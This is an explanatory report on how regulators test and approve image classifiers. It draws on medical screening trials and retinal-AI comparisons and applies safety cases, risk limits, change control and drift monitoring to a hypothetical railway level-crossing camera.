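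The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 338 cancers in that group and 262 in the other. False alarms led to callbacks for 1.5% of women in the AI-supported group and 1.4% in the other.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that screening failed to catch in time. These are called interval cancers, and doctors diagnose them after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, according to results published in January 2026. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't establish a reduction.

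Sensitivity rose from 73.8% (262 of 355 cancers) to 80.5% (338 of 420). The radiologists in the AI-supported group found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next screening would have found, and finding them earlier may be a gain if earlier treatment works better. Some may have been harmless. Sensitivity rises either way, so it can't show whether the extra detections helped the women. Comparing deaths could, but it would take many more years and probably more women.

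MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a medical image classifier can save work without obvious harm. It tested one version of one product, used by Swedish radiologists with a particular reading routine. It didn't test letting the software dismiss low-risk X-rays without any human reading them.

A railway could randomise which crossings or weeks have the camera on, but collisions are too rare to use as the outcome. With 136 crossings, it could instead compare delays, use of the override, and signallers' responses to staged obstacles with the camera on and off.

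### Who controlled the evidence

Companies took part in all of these studies, but their influence on the results varied a great deal.

| Study | Who held the images and correct labels | Who did the analysis | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR trial (Abràmoff and colleagues) | Outside contractors, until the database closed | A statistical team that couldn't see the labels during the trial | Full results for one named product |
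| Veterans Affairs (Lee and colleagues) | The department's hospitals | Department and university researchers | Results for seven algorithms without names |
| England (Rudnicka and colleagues) | An NHS hospital trust | University and NHS researchers | Results for eight named products |
| Thai clinics (Beede and colleagues) | The clinics took the images, and the system sent them to the cloud | Google's researchers and a Thai partner | How staff worked with one named product |
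| MASAI | The Swedish screening service and the researchers | Researchers led from Lund University | Full results for one named product |

IDx paid for its own trial, and the paper's lead author ran the company. To protect the result, IDx paid one contractor to manage the data and another to lock the software, hold the images and results in escrow, and deny IDx access to them until the end of the trial. This arrangement would suit a crossing project in which only the developer has the money for a trial. It prevents tampering with the results, but the company can still influence the research question, which patients to exclude, and how the required performance is described. In this trial, a lower limit of 75% was described as a target of 85%.

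In Chile, a health ministry commission designed the protocol for validating a tool made by TeleDx. Arenas-Cavalli, Abarca and colleagues, some of whom were from the company, reported the results in *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening tool* (2021). On 1,123 examinations, sensitivity was 94.6% and specificity 74.3% "at the optimal operating point". If the team chose that point using the same examinations, the figures are probably slightly too high.

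The Veterans Affairs researchers agreed to hide the companies' names to encourage participation. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, object that buyers could then learn that some products were much worse than others, but not which ones. They want to admit only companies that accept open publication, and to publish a list of every company invited. Four of the nine researchers also worked on the English comparison, so they were defending their own method, but the objection is a good one because the algorithm that missed a quarter of the most advanced cases may still be on sale.

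Anonymity doesn't seem to have attracted many companies. The Veterans Affairs study kept companies anonymous, and five of the 23 invited (about 22%) completed it. In England, where the researchers published names, eight of 25 (32%) took part. The studies were several years apart, so other things may explain the difference. In Tanzania, a comparison on 2,068 photographs from 689 patients included four of 26 systems, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. Some of the others didn't meet the comparison's criteria.

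Google and the maker of IDx-DR were invited to take part in both America and England, but neither appears among the participants. The two largest independent comparisons described here therefore lack two of the best-known retinal systems. The companies may have had good reasons, such as unsuitable camera requirements. As buyers, health services could require both to take part.

### The AI Airlock

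Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with developers earlier, when neither side is sure what evidence a new kind of product needs. Its AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out a product and the rules that apply to it. A company brings a product and an unresolved question, which the regulator works on with the company, the health service and the private bodies that certify medical devices. Taking part doesn't mean the product is approved.

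The pilot ended in 2025. Its products included software that summarises radiology reports, a tool that predicts which lung patients are at high risk, and a service that monitors AI products already running in hospitals. None of these is strictly an image classifier. The pilot mainly identified gaps in existing guidance on questions such as how much a product should explain to its users, how to test for made-up statements in a language model's output, and how companies and hospitals should share the job of noticing when performance drops. A second round, announced in October 2025, included products for cancer diagnosis and eye disease.

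The pilot wasn't designed to measure error rates on a large scale, so it is much weaker evidence about any single product than the English comparison or MASAI. It is useful for settling questions before a company spends money on the wrong trial. A rail regulator could use the same format to decide whether a camera classifier that replaces an existing obstacle detector counts as an upgrade, and whether a signaller watching a screen counts as an independent check.

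## Deciding on release and controlling what follows

After the tests and trials, the regulator has miss rates for several groups of people, robustness figures, results from a year of silent running and a list of signallers' complaints. It must still decide whether trains may rely on the camera. In the railway industry, such decisions are usually based on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The European railway standard EN 50129 requires one, and Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that car and medical regulation increasingly do too.

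### A safety case for the crossing camera

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is the easiest part to neglect. A result of no misses in 3,000 staged scenes supports a claim about next winter's trains only if the staged scenes resemble real ones, the railway installs the version the laboratory tested, and nobody trained the classifier on the test pictures. Each condition is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

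For the level-crossing camera, the main claim could read: "At the listed crossings, in daylight with visibility above 200 metres, version 4 of the classifier and its backup radar together miss no more than 1 in 25,000 obstacles." A short case might divide it like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 1 in 25,000 is strict enough | Hazard assessment, traffic counts, accident records | Obstacles may be more common than the assumed 1 in 10,000 closures |
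| The equipment knows when it is outside its operating conditions | Visibility meter, limits on brightness and sharpness | Some dangerous condition may be missing from the list |
| The camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 obstacles in every named group | About 3,000 staged scenes for each group without a miss | Real trespassers may be harder to see than volunteers |
| The radar detects at least 96% of the obstacles that the camera misses | Tests of both on the same scenes | Both may fail for a reason that nobody staged |
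| The installed system is the tested one | Digital fingerprint, tests on the trackside computer | Someone may knock the camera sideways |
| Staff respond properly when the system refuses to answer | Silent running, simulator trials | Habits may change once the trial is over |

The last column is the most useful to the decision-maker. If obstacles are twice as common as assumed, the railway will have twice as many dangerous errors, even if the camera performs as well as expected. Someone should therefore be assigned to count obstacles during the first year.

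Small doubts also add up, so a case with many well-supported parts can be weaker than it looks. A regulator that is 95% confident in each of the six supporting claims, and treats them as independent, can be only about 74% confident that all six are true. The calculation is crude, since the crossing may still be safe if one claim is slightly wrong.

### How much credit a second barrier deserves

The radar assumed earlier detects 96% of the obstacles that the camera misses, which allows the camera to miss 1 in 1,000 obstacles instead of 1 in 25,000.

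Whether a second barrier deserves this credit depends on what it can detect. Radar sends out its own waves, which pass through fog and rain much better than light does. In railway field tests that Yan and Bengtsson describe, radar detected more obstacles than cameras did, especially at a distance, but could merge two objects close together into one. That hardly matters at a crossing, where detecting one object is enough reason to stop the train. An inductive loop, a wire under the track that senses metal, also works in fog and heavy rain. But it can't detect a pedestrian, so it deserves credit only for cars.

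Shared causes of failure quickly reduce the credit the radar can be given. The camera and the radar might depend on the same power supply, or on the same incorrect map of the area to watch. Suppose a fifth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar fail, and the radar detects 96% of the rest. Together they would miss about 1 in 4,300 obstacles, almost six times the limit. Even if the radar detected 99% of the rest, they would meet the limit only if shared causes accounted for no more than about 3% of the camera's misses.

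Testing the radar only on obstacles the camera misses takes almost as many scenes as testing the pair directly. To show with 95% confidence that the radar detects at least 96% of these obstacles, the laboratory needs 74 of them, all detected by the radar. But a camera that misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles has to process about 74,000 blocked scenes to produce 74 misses, and testing the pair directly would take 75,000. The laboratory could collect misses faster with an earlier, weaker version of the classifier, but the safety case would then have to argue that the two versions miss obstacles for the same reasons.

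A design for driverless freight trains relies heavily on this kind of credit. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate the risk for three independent modules, each with two detection channels, and a voter that combines their outputs. They conclude that the obstacle detection deserves high confidence even with realistic uncertainty about its neural networks. The calculation helps identify which component matters most, but its result is sound only if the modules are independent.

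A signaller who checks the same picture as the classifier deserves less credit as a barrier than a radar, because fog or mud on the lens affects both the signaller and the classifier. Automation bias can remove most of the remaining protection, as in the earlier example where seeing the word "clear" made the human check almost worthless. A signaller who looks out of the window before the label appears is a much better barrier.

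### Where to set the limit

Regulators have three main ways to decide how safe is safe enough, and they can lead to different answers for the same camera.

The first option is a fixed failure rate. The limit used here, 1 miss in 25,000, comes from tolerating one wrong "clear" in a century across 136 crossings. Everyone knows the target in advance, and a laboratory can test whether the classifier meets it. But somebody had to choose one error per century, and nothing about the crossings shows that two would be too many. A fixed rate also gives the developer no reason to improve the classifier once it has passed.

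Another approach is to require that the camera be no worse than current practice. This is easy to defend in public, and it prevents a regulator from rejecting a camera for faults that people share. But current practice is hard to measure. To show that signallers miss no more than 1 in 2,000 obstacles, the railway would have to stage about 6,000 obstacles and the signallers would have to miss none of them. Staging obstacles also changes how signallers behave, and one who has seen ten dummies on the tracks will no longer respond as usual.

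The risk can also shift to different people even when the total number of misses stays the same. Suppose the signaller and the camera each miss 5 obstacles in 10,000. If the signaller's misses are spread across different kinds of obstacle and the camera's are all people lying down, the camera is no worse on average but is much more dangerous for anyone who falls.

British law takes the remaining approach, which requires the railway to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose cameras alone would give ten wrong "clears" in a century across the 136 crossings, and adding radar would prevent nine of them. If one wrong "clear" in five kills someone, the radars would prevent about 0.018 deaths a year. At £2 million for each death prevented, that is worth £36,000 a year. If each radar costs £20,000 and lasts 20 years, they cost £136,000 a year in total, almost four times as much.

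These figures are invented, but the ambiguous result is realistic. Two reasonable inspectors could disagree about whether a factor of four makes the cost "grossly disproportionate". At a crossing with ten times the average risk, the radar would clearly be worth buying.

A sensible approach for the crossing would be to set a fixed rate that no camera may exceed, check that no group is worse off than today, and then look for cheap improvements. The partners should agree on all three methods before the tests, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose whichever one the camera passes.

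### Four possible decisions

A regulator doesn't have to choose between full approval and refusal:

| Decision | When it fits the crossing camera | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It misses too many obstacles, and no restriction would prevent the errors | The railway keeps a worse system |
| Approve for narrower conditions | Nearly all the misses happen in fog or darkness, which equipment can measure | The railway gradually stretches the conditions |
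| Approve with supervision | The test results are good, but nobody has used the camera for long | The supervisor stops looking |
| Approve | Every part of the safety case holds, and the remaining doubts are tolerable | A later change undermines the evidence |

Approval with supervision can be the worst of the four options, though it appeals to nervous committees as a compromise. If the signaller can't notice a wrong "clear" in time, the railway has in effect approved the camera without restrictions. The regulator should therefore accept supervision only if a trial has shown that supervisors catch planted errors. It should also make the approval expire after a set period, such as two years, because a temporary arrangement can easily become permanent.

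People who had no part in the project should probably decide whether to release the camera, after the regulator's staff who helped design the tests explain the evidence to them. Those staff know the camera better than anyone else outside the company but, as noted earlier, may be reluctant to reject it. A large regulator can have another department decide. A small one could borrow two engineers from an aviation authority or a railway regulator abroad, and publish their reasons, including any disagreement. The developer should answer questions but have no vote.

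### Ready-made structures for the argument

The partners don't have to invent the structure of the case themselves. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the larger system and the scope of the case.
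2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Collect suitable data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Put it into the system and check that it still works there.

At each stage the developer argues why the result is good enough, so the safety case grows along with the classifier. For example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the machine-learning component of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. This is a lot of documentation for one component, but a railway regulator is used to handling that much.

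AMLAS is meant for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use, so it suits the crossing camera but not a classifier that keeps learning after it is installed beside the track. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) also notes that AMLAS safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness. Signallers' habits and the radar therefore belong in the safety case for the whole crossing.

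UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, covers the whole system. The developer must produce a safety case and work through long lists of hazards and pitfalls, either dealing with each one or explaining why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't prescribe tests or pass marks. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, measurements taken in service to check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For the crossing, one indicator could be how often the tracks are really blocked.

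ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which was hard to apply to image classifiers because it requires a complete specification. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers identify the vehicle's hazards, derive requirements for the AI component and its data, test the component, make an assurance argument, and continue to monitor the component in use. As a publicly available specification (PAS), the document has less standing than a full international standard.

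A railway could keep EN 50129 for the whole crossing, use AMLAS for the classifier inside it, and take the indicators from UL 4600. A regulator would still have to choose the acceptable miss rate, as it would with the three-property argument that the FAA and GE are exploring for aircraft.

### Do safety cases only confirm what their authors believe?

A Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". His review, quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), found that it missed the key dangers and was virtually worthless as a safety tool. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the review's phrase "culture of paper safety" to describe organisations that write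 elaborate arguments but do little to make them true.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies partly in the method. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away contrary evidence, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Hobbs reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

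The bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes* (2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's concern that regulators who read a safety case adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it instead of challenging them. Peter Ladkin asks in reply why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator don't suffer badly from the same bias. His question was fair in 2014, but the 737 MAX has since made civil aviation a weaker example for defending safety cases.

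Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject some other objections for resting on false premises, such as the belief that developers write a safety case only at the end. They point out that one could question any safety activity in the same way, and concede that the effectiveness of safety cases is largely unproven. Two of the three helped to write AMLAS, so they have an interest in safety cases being effective, which makes the concession more convincing.

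The best argument for safety cases is that working without one doesn't remove the bias. An engineer who believes in the camera will still choose tests it is likely to pass and interpret doubtful results in its favour, and outsiders will find it harder to trace the reasoning. A written argument gives critics something specific to challenge, but this helps only if there are critics with enough time and money to examine it properly.

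The crossing project could therefore pay a second team to argue in writing that the camera is not safe enough. This team would get the classifier, the test results and perhaps 500 staged scenes of its own choosing. If it found that the camera misses people who crouch beside a barrier, the developer would have to respond with evidence. If a competent team tried and found nothing serious, the regulator would learn much more from that than from another hundred pages by the developer.

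### Changing the classifier after approval

Retraining can change every parameter of a classifier, so a test of version 4 is weak evidence about version 5. The partners can rerun the stored test scenes quickly, since one computer that needs a tenth of a second per scene can process 75,000 scenes in about two hours. Most of the effort goes into preparing a new safety case and making a new release decision.

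The FDA can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A law of December 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to do this for devices that use AI. The FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. Unlike the law, this guidance isn't binding.

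A plan has three parts, which the crossing project could fill in like this:

- **Description of modifications:** The developer may retrain the classifier up to four times a year with new pictures from the listed crossings. The camera, the two labels and the operating conditions stay the same.
- **Modification protocol:** The laboratory runs each new version on the 75,000 stored scenes and on 3,000 new ones from crossings that the developer didn't use for training. A single miss means that the old version stays in service.
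- **Impact assessment:** The main benefit is better detection in snow. The main risk is that the classifier gets worse at something else, which the stored scenes should reveal unless the new weakness concerns a scene that nobody has staged.

Using a new camera or operating at night would fall outside this plan, so the developer would have to apply again. The FDA can require a manufacturer to notify it if a device doesn't work as intended under an accepted plan.

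The FDA's guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically. A regulator should be more cautious about automatic updates at a crossing, because nobody would check a new version before a train depended on it.

American manufacturers can often get a new device onto the market by showing that it is as safe and effective as an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. This prevents standards from slipping gradually. The crossing project needs a similar rule that compares each update with the original version. If each update were instead allowed to miss 10% more obstacles than the one before, the tenth could miss about 2.6 times as many as the original.

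The weakness of such plans is that the regulator accepts a procedure before anyone has seen its results. A manufacturer that runs its own protocol also decides, in practice, what counts as a pass. The FDA's request for test data independent of the training data, and generally from different sites, helps, but having the public laboratory run the tests would help more.

### Noticing that the classifier has got worse

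Even an unchanged classifier can get worse as its surroundings change, so the railway has to keep measuring. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of all scenes when it enters service, and the railway wants to know if that rises to 2%. Staff label a random sample of *n* scenes and compare their labels with the classifier's. The railway accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise. With p₀ for the old error rate and p₁ for the new one, the usual approximation is:

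n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points below which 95% and 80% of a standard normal distribution lie. With error rates of 0.01 and 0.02, *n* is about 790. The railway would expect about eight errors in the sample if nothing had changed and 16 if the rate had doubled, and would raise the alarm at 13 or more. Calculated exactly, the chance of a false alarm is about 6%, slightly above the 5% target. At 20 labelled scenes a day, the check takes about 40 days.

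Repeated checks like this also raise false alarms. A railway that runs one every three months, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm in five years.

The method does not work for missed obstacles. The railway would need about 200,000 blocked scenes to detect a rise in the miss rate from 1 in 25,000 to 2 in 25,000 with the same certainty. At the assumed rate, the 136 crossings together produce about 250 such scenes a year, so the check would take about 800 years.

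The railway can still notice a large deterioration. If the camera began to miss 5% of obstacles, it would miss about 12 a year, and most of these would show up as disagreements with the radar. Staff could also stage one obstacle at each crossing every month, or 1,632 a year. If the camera still missed 1 in 1,000, it would miss one or two of these, compared with about 16 if it had declined to 1 in 100. The share of scenes that the system refuses and the average brightness of the pictures may change sooner, though a change in either would not prove that the camera is missing more obstacles.

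The safety case should state what happens after an alarm. At the crossing, signallers could go back to checking the tracks themselves until someone finds the cause. If the safety case leaves that decision open, people will have to make it under pressure from delayed trains.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many safety components. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how developers measured it. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against tampering with training data and against adversarial examples. They can use backup systems to achieve robustness.

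The article sets no numerical thresholds. A developer could call a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 appropriate while a regulator demanded 1 in 25,000, and both could cite the same sentence in support. The Commission is supposed to work with metrology institutes and others to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical standards should add more detail.

Those standards are late, and so is the setting up of national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

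An odd side effect of the delay is that a developer who lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This spares developers from certifying old products again, but it also gives them a reason not to retrain a classifier when retraining might make it safer. The recital explaining the rule doesn't settle whether retraining counts as a significant change.

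Article 15 will apply directly to retinal classifiers and other medical devices. Only a few articles of the act apply to aircraft, cars and most railway equipment. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into the laws for those products, so a crossing camera could face much the same demands, but later and through railway law. The act doesn't apply in Britain.

The act also supports joint testing. Every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, comparable to Britain's AI Airlock, in operation by 2 August 2027. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the legal definition sets a time limit and allows tests in real conditions where appropriate. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a process in which the company and the authority agree on a plan, work through the legal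 questions, and finish with an exit report on the activities and results.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the bodies that assess products for approval must then take the exit report "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up assessment to a reasonable extent. This saves developers from repeating good tests. But it also makes assessors more likely to agree with the supervising authority, which is a problem if that authority became too fond of the project. Describing failed tests in the exit report as fully as successful ones would reduce this risk.

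Ahern (2025) also warns that member states may struggle to find enough capable staff, and that they may interpret the act differently if each runs its sandbox in its own way. A developer could then pick the most lenient country.

For products such as railway equipment, sandboxes become available only once the sector's own law includes the matching requirements. In the meantime, the 2026 regulation allows, but does not require, member states to permit tests in real conditions under a national framework. The developer and the responsible authority have to agree on a test plan, and the bodies that run public infrastructure have to cooperate and remove practical barriers, including barriers to physical access. The developer of a crossing camera would need this cooperation because it can't stage obstacles on a working railway without the track operator's consent.
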